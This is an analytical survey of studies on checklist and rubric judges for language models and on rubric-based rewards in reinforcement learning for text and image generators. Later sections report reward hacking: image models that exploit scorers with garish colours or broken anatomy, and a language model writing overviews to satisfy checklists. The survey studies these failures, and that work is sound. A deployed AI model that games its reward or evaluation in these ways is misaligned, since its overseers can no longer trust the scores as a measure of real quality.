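Few prompts come with a lawyer's model answer, so other methods derive their questions from a general quality or from the prompt alone. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods. CheckEval breaks qualities such as the fluency of a summary into yes-or-no questions and uses the share of "yes" answers as the score. TICK has a language model write two to eight questions for each prompt, and these checklists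 increased correlations with human ratings in tests by TICK's developers.

Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether a judge needs a checklist every time. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways, including TICK's, and tried them with eight judge models. The judges chose the better response in 885 pairs and graded 250 responses from 1 to 5. They first did each evaluation ten times without a checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues then compared three policies: never using a checklist, always using one, and using one only when the ten judgements were inconsistent.

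Suppose a judge prefers the first response seven times and the second three times. The inconsistency is 3, the number of votes for the less popular response. If the threshold is 3 or lower, the judge repeats the comparison with a checklist.

When comparing pairs, six of the eight judges were least accurate without a checklist. Using checklists selectively often beat both always using them and never using them, with statistically significant differences in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. When judges gave grades from 1 to 5, none of the differences was significant. For every judge on this task, at least one checklist type did better than no checklist and at least one did worse, but with six types this could happen by chance.

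The grading task was a poor test of whether checklists help. The people who provided the standard agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, but their grades correlated at only 0.35 on the easier prompts and 0.52 on the harder ones. No judge can agree closely with such an inconsistent standard. The final grade was also an average of ten grades, which had already removed most of the random variation that a checklist might reduce. The judges apparently answered the questions and then chose a grade themselves, so this experiment also tested implicit aggregation, unlike CheckEval's count.

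Furuhashi and colleagues also looked for individual questions that lowered agreement with human scores. They took the checklists that had moved a small judge's scores away from the human ones and removed one question at a time. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B. About 40% of the questions had made agreement worse, though usually only slightly. But when the researchers read a sample of these questions, more than 85% seemed reasonable, and most of those resembled questions that people had written for the same prompts.

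They take this as a sign that human grades are inconsistent. That is plausible, but a sensible question can also do harm if a small model answers it wrongly or gives it too much weight.

### When a rubric makes the judge worse

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found much greater harm. Their judge did use explicit aggregation, preferring the response with the higher weighted total.

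The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the right response, for two sets of response pairs. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. PPE contains human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

| | GPT-4o on JudgeBench | GPT-4o on PPE | Llama 3.1 405B on JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B on PPE |
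|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Recursive Rubric Decomposition | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone reduced accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all four columns. On JudgeBench, both judges did worse than guessing. Ties may be part of the reason. Two responses that meet the same vague criteria get the same total, and if a tie counts as a wrong choice, accuracy can fall below 50%. Letting the rubric writer see sample responses raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 11 points compared with using no rubric, but slightly reduced accuracy in the other three columns.

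Shen and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain how a rubric can do harm. Each criterion $k$ has an *edge* $\mu_k$, which is positive if its verdicts tend to favour the better response, zero if they are random and negative if they favour the worse one. If the errors have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ whichever response is better, the probability that the weighted total picks the wrong response has an upper limit:

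$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(\sum_k w_k\mu_k)^2}{2\,\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}}\right)$$

The denominator contains the variance of the weighted errors, which grows when errors are correlated, as in the argument about averaging. Criteria that point the wrong way shrink the numerator. If ten criteria each have a weight of 1 and an edge of 0.2, the weighted edges sum to 2, and the square of that sum is 4. If three of the ten have an edge of −0.2 instead, the sum falls to 0.8 and its square to 0.64. The method tries to remove such criteria because, strictly, the limit holds only when every edge is positive.

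In that method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then writes a first list of criteria. If more than two responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into more specific ones. For example, if most responses about chest pain meet "gives good safety advice", the model might replace this with "tells the user to call an ambulance" and "warns the user not to drive".

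The method then discards any criterion on which a response from the weak model Llama 3 8B beats one from GPT-4o, and any that largely repeats another. It stops after discarding 15 proposed criteria in total. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Finally, it reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts are correlated, using $\mathbf{w} = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Suppose three criteria each have a variance of 1, two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. The first two each get a weight of $1/\sqrt{1.8}$, or about 0.75, and the third gets 1. Together, the correlated pair counts about 1.5 times as much as the third, instead of twice as much, so the formula corrects only part of the double counting.

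For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the choice of criteria mattered much more than their weights. The method reached 70.0% with equal weights, and adjusting the weights added 3.3 points.

It is less clear how much of the total 17.7-point gain comes from splitting criteria. The sample responses came from GPT-4o and from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, accuracy was only 62.3%, so about 11 of the 17.7 points depended on Gemini's answers. Many JudgeBench questions have a right answer, and a rubric writer that has seen Gemini's solution may put that answer in the rubric. The judge without a rubric had no such help, so a fairer test would show it the same sample responses.

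The filter also relies on good criteria favouring GPT-4o over Llama 3 8B. This is usually reasonable, but the weaker model's response may be better in one respect, such as brevity. The filter would then discard a valid criterion.

### Repeating the same judgement

These experiments mostly measure agreement with people or fixed labels, and much less is known about whether a judge gives the same grade twice. Furuhashi and colleagues provide some evidence on this for holistic grades. When a judge graded the same response ten times without a checklist, the standard deviation was usually between 0.3 and 0.8 points on the five-point scale, and most often below 0.5. A standard deviation of 0.4 is a tenth of the scale's range, close to the rough estimate of 0.11 from *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*.

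The repeat noise Yazdani and colleagues measured on checklists is lower. Even if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten checks has a standard deviation of only about 0.07, which suggests that a checklist is more repeatable. This is weak evidence because the judges and tasks were different. A lower standard deviation also helps less if the real differences between responses are smaller on a checklist.

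Furuhashi and colleagues' experiment could provide a better comparison because the same judges evaluated the same responses ten times with a checklist and ten times without one. But its main results compare human ratings with the majority vote or average of each set of ten evaluations.

Zhang had Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 label 90 ASQA and TruthfulQA answers, then label them again with an irrelevant sentence added to either the answer or the reference. This comes close to repeating a judgement. Across 360 comparisons for each design, the label changed 12 times when the judge split the answer and 15 times when it used the holistic rubric.

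That difference is too small to favour either design. Splitting the answer looked steadier on ASQA, with 8 changes in 200 compared with 14, but its judges also missed many more of the incomplete answers there. This may explain the steadiness, since a judge that labels nearly everything "supported" rarely changes its verdict.

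## Do checklist rewards train language models better than single-score rewards?

A judge can agree well with people on a fixed set of answers and still make a poor reward, because training keeps producing new answers. The direct test is to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare the results. This comparison is most informative about the effect of counting criteria when both judges have equally detailed instructions, the final test doesn't reuse the training rubric, and the experimenters repeat each run with several random seeds.

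### Rubrics written from reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, in separate runs on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) used the question and its reference answer to write a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. It labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

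One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full dose is calculated as 780 mEq, but the recommended starting dose is about 150 mEq. The rubric's two essential criteria are that the response uses the right formula and recommends about 150 mEq. Because the rubric contains the right dose, a judge can grade the response without working it out.

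GRPO drew 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The experiment compared five rewards:

- **Bare rating.** The judge sees the question and the response and gives a score from 1 to 10. Its only guidance is that 1 is very poor and 10 is excellent.
- **Rating against the reference.** The judge also sees the reference answer.
- **Generic checklist.** Four criteria, such as being correct and concise, are the same for every question and have equal weight.
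- **Explicit aggregation.** This uses the question's own rubric, with weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.
- **Implicit aggregation.** This uses the same rubric but returns one score from 1 to 10.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, with relative gains over the bare rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

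This result supports using rubrics, but not counting criteria. The winning reward was a single overall score that the judge gave with the rubric in view, and it beat a single overall score given without one. Explicit aggregation, which did count criteria, used the same rubrics and judge but did somewhat worse. The generic checklist also did poorly, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to criteria that miss what each question requires. Another possible reason is that four equally weighted checks allow only five different rewards, so many responses in a group will tie.

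The wording of the pitfalls may have hurt explicit aggregation. Gunjal and colleagues state that pitfalls are phrased positively, so that meeting one earns points. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric is "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If the judge took this literally, a response that met every other criterion would score 1.0 (5.3/5.3) without the warning and only 0.83 (4.4/5.3) with it. A judge that gives one overall rating would probably interpret the item as intended. The effect may be small, since removing all pitfalls left the HealthBench score at 37.2% in a separate test, though it isn't clear which aggregation that test used.

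### How much of the gain comes from the reference answer?

In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in this experiment used implicit aggregation.

| Reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Bare rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against the reference | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without the reference | 32.0 |
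| Model-written rubric, with the reference | 35.9 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

The best result is 12 points above the bare rating. Showing the judge the reference answer accounts for 7.8 of those points, and turning that answer into a rubric adds the other 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric reward as significantly better than rating against the reference, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points.

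Rubrics helped even when written without a reference answer, and the rubric writer's expertise doesn't seem to be the main reason. When six models wrote rubrics from the conversations alone, models trained with those rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. Rubrics by Qwen-7B-Instruct, which presumably has less medical knowledge than the judge, led to a score of 31.9%, 8 points higher than training with the bare rating. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what to look for. A single-score judge given a few paragraphs of careful guidance might provide some of the same benefit, but the experiment didn't test one.

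The tests are only partly independent of the training rewards. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but the benchmark awards points for specific content, much as the training rubrics do. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond is a better check because its questions have fixed answers, and the gain on it was much smaller.

Gunjal and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They tested each model ten times on GPQA-Diamond, which measures variation in testing but not in training. Two sets of rubrics with apparently the same design, both written by o3-mini with the reference answers, led to scores of 35.9% and 37.2% in separate comparisons. Differences of about a point, such as the one between physicians' and model-written rubrics, may therefore be due to chance.

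### The same judge with and without a checklist

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested their single-score judge much more fairly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and made checklists for 130,000 of those requests.

Four small models of different sizes first answered each request. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then wrote the checklist by listing the ways a response could fail and giving each requirement a weight from 0 to 100. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", the checklist requires that the text contain the word (weight 100) and be a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75).

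The same large model scored each response from 0 to 100 on every requirement. It scored each requirement 25 times, and the scores were averaged to reduce noise. If a program could check a requirement exactly, such as whether a word appears, the program's result was averaged with the model's score. The total was a weighted average of the requirement scores.

Viswanathan and colleagues used these totals to label the better of two responses before training, whereas GRPO would use them as rewards during training. They drew two responses to each request, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one requirement, and labelled the response with the higher total as the better one. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The size of the score differences affects which pairs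 enter the training data, but DPO uses only which response has the higher total.

The researchers compared the checklist with two *reward models*, which learn from preference data to give a response one overall score, and with two other uses of the same 72B judge. In the first, called Ultrafeedback, the judge rated four fixed qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, and the ratings were averaged. In the second, the judge got nearly the same instructions as the checklist judge and again gave 25 scores from 0 to 100, but each score was for the whole response.

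The first three benchmarks in the table test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two test ordinary chat. The Arena-Hard figures are adjusted for style and the AlpacaEval figures for length.

| Source of training pairs | IFEval (strict, by prompt) | InFoBench | FollowBench (share of constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
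| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Ratings of four fixed qualities | 69.1 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| One overall rating | 68.9 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The paper's title overstates these results. Checklists beat both reward models on the three instruction-following benchmarks, although they led ArmoRM by only 0.6 points on InFoBench. Skywork beat checklists on both chat benchmarks. Checklists were the only source of training pairs that didn't lower any of the five scores, though they raised the strict IFEval score by only 0.1 points.

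The last two rows matter most for comparing counting with a single score. With the same judge and nearly the same instructions, the checklist led on all five benchmarks, by 2.9 to 8.0 points. One of the paper's examples suggests why. When asked for an overall score, the judge gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of broken words from several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. The overall score for the broken words was still 100 when averaged over 25 requests.

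Other differences also favoured the checklist. The checklist judge gave a response with four requirements 100 scores, while the overall judge gave it 25. The checklist method also used programs and a list of likely failures. It still improved the model without the programs. On a stricter FollowBench measure, which requires a response to meet every constraint, the starting model scored 71.4, the method without programs 73.8, and the full method 75.3.

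The list of failures seems to matter more. When the large model wrote checklists from the request alone, the trained model scored 69.5 on strict IFEval, well below the starting model and close to the result with one overall rating. It met 82.5% of constraints on FollowBench, no better than the starting model, but still did well on InFoBench, with 84.3. Shen and colleagues similarly found that their judges became less accurate with rubrics written from the prompt alone.

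In early runs, checklists also led some models to write a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues dealt with this by adding one requirement with the maximum weight to every checklist: the response must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and suit the context. Checking this requires judging the whole response, so their final checklist is partly holistic.

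The five benchmarks are separate from the training checklists, but InFoBench and FollowBench also score a response by how many stated requirements it meets. This could be why the checklist's advantage is clearest on those two. The study has no learning curves or repeated runs, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their models showed moderate variance on IFEval.

### One criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues used the same rubric for both kinds of reward, with 13 criteria ranging from following the prompt to originality. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, and a frozen copy of the same model judged the stories. In the baseline, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each story one score, as in implicit aggregation.

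In their own method, the judge chose the better of two stories on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on that criterion was the share of the other seven stories in its group that it beat. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps.

The trained models then competed with the starting model on FictionBench, a set of writing prompts with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The baseline won 57.5% of comparisons and the new method 73.9%. But the new method changes two things at once, and a comparison of all four combinations suggests that judging criteria separately explains little of the gain. These are the percentages of comparisons won:

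| | Judge scores each story | Judge compares stories in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric from the start | 57.5 | 69.6 |
| Criteria added one at a time | 55.7 | 73.9 |

Comparing stories in pairs instead of scoring them raised the win rate by 12.1 points with the whole rubric and by 18.2 points with criteria added one at a time. Adding criteria one at a time, rather than using the whole rubric, lowered the win rate by 1.8 points with scores and raised it by 4.3 points with pairs. The 4.3-point gain is uncertain, because three random orders of the criteria led to win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. On another writing benchmark, pairwise comparison with the whole rubric scored slightly higher than the full method (82.0 against 80.9).

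Pairwise comparison with the whole rubric came close to the full method, which is evidence against the idea that an overall comparison loses most of the information about each criterion. The full method also needs far more judging. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons, while the baseline needs eight scores.

The result was the opposite for health advice. Motwani and colleagues trained the model on HealthBench conversations with 13 general criteria, such as factual correctness and recognising an emergency. Training with the whole-rubric score improved on the starting model by 8.26%, compared with 13.40% for scoring criteria introduced one at a time. Adding comparisons in pairs raised the gain slightly, to 14.60%. On a subset whose test criteria several physicians had checked, the three gains were 7.53%, 23.87% and 25.38%.

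Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score health criteria reliably without a comparison because these criteria are easier to verify. It's easier to check whether a response lists a drug's side effects than to decide whether a story has a clear plot. If this plausible explanation is right, separate criteria help most when each has a fairly definite answer. But the gradual introduction of criteria could also explain the gain. The experiments don't include a run that scores all 13 criteria separately from the first step with fixed weights, which would have settled the question.

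The health results also complicate the finding that generic criteria make poor rewards. Training on 13 general criteria did about as well as training on a separate rubric for each conversation on the full benchmark (13.40% against 13.52%) and much better on the checked subset (23.87% against 10.52%). The 13 criteria were more detailed than the four used by Gunjal and colleagues. Motwani and colleagues had also derived them partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the test was not independent of the training criteria.

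The evidence on fiction is more independent. Three annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the checklist-trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. The annotators did not compare it with the single-score baseline. On a third benchmark, three AI judges preferred the checklist-trained model to the starting model more often than they preferred the baseline to the starting model. However, one judge, Claude 4.5 Opus, gave the checklist-trained model's stories a slightly lower rubric score (40.0) than the starting model's (40.8).

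### When a more accurate judge trains a worse model

A checklist reward depends on its verdicts, so more accurate verdicts should produce better models. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by changing only the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science questions from Gunjal and colleagues' collection, always with explicit aggregation. They did not include a single-score reward for comparison.

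Most of their judges were *probes*, small classifiers that estimate from a language model's internal activity whether a response meets a criterion. The language model reads the question, the response and one criterion, but doesn't write a verdict. The probes learn from GPT-4o's verdicts, so they are an inexpensive way to approximate its judgments.

The table shows how well each judge's verdicts matched GPT-4o's on a fixed set of responses, and how GPT-4o scored the model trained with that judge. The agreement measure is macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" verdicts equally and is 1 for a perfect match. The model's GPT-4o score before training was 0.232.

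| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 8B probe had the best agreement, but the model trained on its rewards was the worst. Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of responses from the end of each run and found that this probe gave nearly the same high reward to every response in a group, which left GRPO with almost no signal.

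By the end of training, the model might have learned to satisfy the probe on every response, so the uniform rewards may be a result of training rather than the reason it went badly. The agreement figures also come from probes trained on 2,400 responses, while the probes used to reward the model were trained on only 500 and may have been less accurate.

The order of the judges is also uncertain. Xie and colleagues used one random seed and 100 test questions. The 95% confidence interval is 0.573 to 0.708 for the model trained with the 1.7B probe, which overlaps with 0.523 to 0.662 for the one trained with written verdicts. These intervals reflect only the choice of test questions, and a second training run could add more variation.

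When the 1.7B model's written verdicts were wrong, they were usually too lenient. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts, 33.7% of all its decisions were wrong passes and 4.2% were wrong failures. For example, one criterion required an explanation that fusion in stars releases energy by converting mass. The response said only that hydrogen turns into helium, and the model passed it. Errors like this reward responses that mention a topic without giving the required explanation. The probe's errors were more balanced, with 6.7% wrong passes and 9.0% wrong failures.

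The main test is close to the training reward, because both use the same type of rubric and verdicts from GPT-4o. On GPQA-Diamond, the model trained with the 1.7B probe improved from 33.5% to 38.8%, which suggests some of the gain was real. Xie and colleagues did not report GPQA-Diamond scores for the models trained with the other judges.

Viswanathan and colleagues also found that a less accurate judge can train a better model. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two responses, their checklist method was right on 88.5% of reasoning items and Skywork on 98.1%. But the model trained with the checklist scored higher than the one trained with Skywork on three of five benchmarks. A judge's accuracy on fixed responses is therefore a weak guide to how well it will work as a reward.

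### Is training more stable?

Nearly all of this evidence is about the quality of the final model. Only Motwani and colleagues report learning curves averaged over several seeds, and the methods they compare differ in more than the number of criteria. The average win rate on FictionBench over five seeds levelled off early, at 55–65%, with the single whole-rubric score, but was still rising towards 75% after 1,300 steps with the full method.

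With both whole-rubric scores and separate criteria, the reward could keep rising without the stories getting better. In one run with the whole-rubric score, the reward climbed steadily to near its maximum while the win rate fluctuated without consistent improvement. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion for 200 steps, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. For pairwise rewards, the reward curve can't show whether stories are improving, because the average win rate within a group is always one half, however good the stories are.

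Gunjal and colleagues' claim that rubrics make rewards more stable across judge sizes rests on eight training runs, one for each combination of judge and reward. These are the trained models' scores:

| Judge | Bare rating (%) | Rubric, implicit aggregation (%) | Gain from the rubric (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0 | 26.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9 | 25.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4 | 26.2 | 0.8 |
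| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 | 2.6 |

The rubric led to a better model with every judge, though by only 0.1 points with the 14B judge. Scores varied across judges almost as much with the rubric (a range of 2.9 points) as without it (3.4 points). Excluding the smallest judge, they varied less without the rubric, with a range of 0.5 points compared with 2.9. The results support only the claim that a rubric may prevent a weak judge from training a much worse model, and the evidence for that comes from a single run.

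Viswanathan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on noise across repeated scores. They varied how many times the judge scored each requirement. If the scores are independent, an average of 3 has about eight times as much random variance as an average of 25. The models trained with the noisier scores did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but their gains on FollowBench were less consistent. Most of that loss was on constraints about content and situation, which take more interpretation to judge.

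## What happens when image checks become the training reward?

When a language model is trained on rewards from a judge model, some problems may arise because the judge gives the same response different verdicts. GenEval's detector and rules always give the same image the same verdict, so random scoring error can't explain problems in an image generator trained on them.

### Training a generator on GenEval's checks

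Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which is a *flow-matching* model. It starts from random noise $x_1$ and moves in small steps towards a picture $x_0$, along the path

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

where $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture). The same starting noise always leads to the same picture. GRPO can't work with such a process, because it needs to make some steps more probable and others less. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step and adjust the direction of travel so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same. Each step is then a random draw from a bell curve centred on the model's prediction, and GRPO moves the centre towards steps that led to above-average pictures.

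For each prompt, the model makes a group of 24 pictures, taking 10 steps per picture in training instead of the usual 40. The pictures look worse, but GRPO only compares them with one another, and training ran more than four times as fast.

The reward uses GenEval's checks but is more forgiving than GenEval's score. For prompts about numbers of objects it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{asked}}|}{N_{\text{asked}}}$$

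so two dogs instead of three earn 0.67, where the benchmark gives zero. For positions and colours, a picture earns part of the reward if the number of objects is right and the rest if the position or colour is right too.

The training prompts came from GenEval's own templates, and Liu and colleagues removed any that matched a test prompt, even if the objects were in the opposite order. After training, the overall GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o. Scores on position prompts, the largest group in training, rose from 0.24 to 0.99. Counting scores rose from 0.50 to 0.95, and scores for two objects with colours rose from 0.52 to 0.86.

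### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

The training objective also subtracts a penalty, $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$, for drifting from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here each step is a bell curve, so the divergence depends on the distance between the two models' predictions for the next step, $\bar{x}_{\text{new}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{start}}$:

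$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{start}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2 \Delta t}$$

where $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of added noise and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step.

Liu and colleagues trained models with and without the penalty to see what it does. They also trained models on PickScore, which gives each picture one overall score. PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures. They measured picture quality on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts, using four metrics. DeQA measures distortion and damaged texture, the aesthetic score estimates beauty, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward estimate human preference.

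| Training reward | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval checks, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval checks, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| PickScore, no penalty | – | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, with penalty | – | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

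Two models trained on GenEval's checks, one with the penalty and one without, both score 0.95 on GenEval. Without the penalty, the DeQA score falls by about a third and ImageReward by half, which the GenEval score doesn't show. The penalty prevents most of this decline but makes training take longer.

The PickScore run without the penalty looks harmless in the table, but its pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results. Liu and colleagues show this in sample pictures but report no measure of diversity. The metrics in the table couldn't have detected the problem because each scores one picture at a time. A reward that scores pictures separately can't detect it either, whether it counts criteria or gives a single overall score.

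### Which defects follow from which reward?

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator, Janus-Pro-1B, separately on several rewards, including HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM. HPS, like PickScore, is a version of CLIP trained on human preferences. Grounding DINO is an object detector that checks the image for the objects named in the prompt. ORM is a multimodal language model that gives one score for how well the image matches the whole prompt. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a larger generator, FLUX.1-dev, on HPSv2 and on UnifiedReward.

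| Reward | What it measures | Visible defect |
|---|---|---|
| HPS, HPSv2 | Preference, one score | Garish, oversaturated colours |
| UnifiedReward | Preference and match with the prompt, one score | Unnaturally dark pictures |
| PickScore, no penalty | Preference, one score | One style, little variety |
| ORM | Match with the prompt, one score | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| Grounding DINO | Match with the prompt, detector checks | Simple scenes centred on the objects |

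ORM gives a single score, but pictures from the model trained with it had the same defect as pictures from the model trained with the detector. What a reward measures may therefore matter more than whether it counts criteria or gives one overall score. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one reward of each kind and on Hong and colleagues' inspection of the pictures.

Whichever reward Hong and colleagues used for training, some images had broken structure, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards detect such flaws, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt.

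| Reward or metric | Scores the clean picture higher | Tie | Scores the flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |

HPS, which judges the whole picture, hardly detects such flaws, scoring the clean picture higher only 53% of the time, close to chance. The detector usually gives both pictures the same score. Neither reward therefore discourages the generator from drawing flaws such as a third arm.

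The table also weakens Liu and colleagues' claim that their penalty left "very little reward hacking", since two of their four quality metrics, DeQA and the aesthetic score, detect broken structure no better than chance. The metrics did detect the damage in the run without the penalty, but a steady DeQA score is weak evidence that hands have five fingers. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on HPSv2 scored higher than the starting model on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, even though its pictures were visibly oversaturated.

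As a remedy, Hong and colleagues added another check to the reward, the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. They first tuned the wording of the question on about 200 labelled pictures. The tuned check scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to the detector reward raised realism on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge, from 0.41 to 0.56. Adding it to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55.

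The WISE results show that a weak generator can become more realistic on average while picking up new faults. The starting model's average realism was only 0.36, and every reward had raised it before the extra check, despite the strange limbs.

Such faults are easier to measure once someone knows what to look for. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a 2026 paper on self-improving image models, uses a second model to answer four yes-or-no questions about every test picture, in order to detect visual styles not requested in the prompt.

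### When four scores are almost the same

Wang and colleagues blame much of the reward hacking on GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify trivial score differences into what they call an *illusory advantage*. Scorers such as HPSv2 are prone to this because they often give near-identical scores to pictures from the same prompt.

Suppose four pictures score 0.290, 0.291, 0.292 and 0.295. The mean is 0.292 and the standard deviation is 0.0019, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. If four other pictures score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, the gaps are fifty times as large but the advantages are the same. If the scorer gives slightly higher marks to brighter colours, training on the first group pushes the generator toward brighter colours as strongly as training on the second pushes it toward something that may matter.

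Wang and colleagues replace raw scores with win rates within the group, the same kind of reward that Motwani and colleagues used for stories. If comparisons among four pictures give a consistent order, the win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Wang and colleagues argue that this wider spread avoids the magnification, and support the claim with a derivation in which the update's size is proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

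This explanation isn't quite right, because the gaps in the numerator shrink along with $\sigma$. A group of near-ties therefore produces advantages as large as any other group's, but no larger. The win rates go through the same division, which turns them into −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 however similar the pictures are. Without the division, which Dr. GRPO leaves out, the near-tied group would count for a fiftieth as much as the other group with raw scores, but just as much with win rates.

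Win rates prevent one unusually high score from dominating a group, and a judge may order two similar pictures more reliably when it compares them side by side. To separate these two possible benefits, Wang and colleagues also trained on UnifiedReward scores converted into win rates. In their own benchmark, UniGenBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro gives yes-or-no verdicts on one to five points per prompt.

| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval |
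|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward score, converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Direct comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 |

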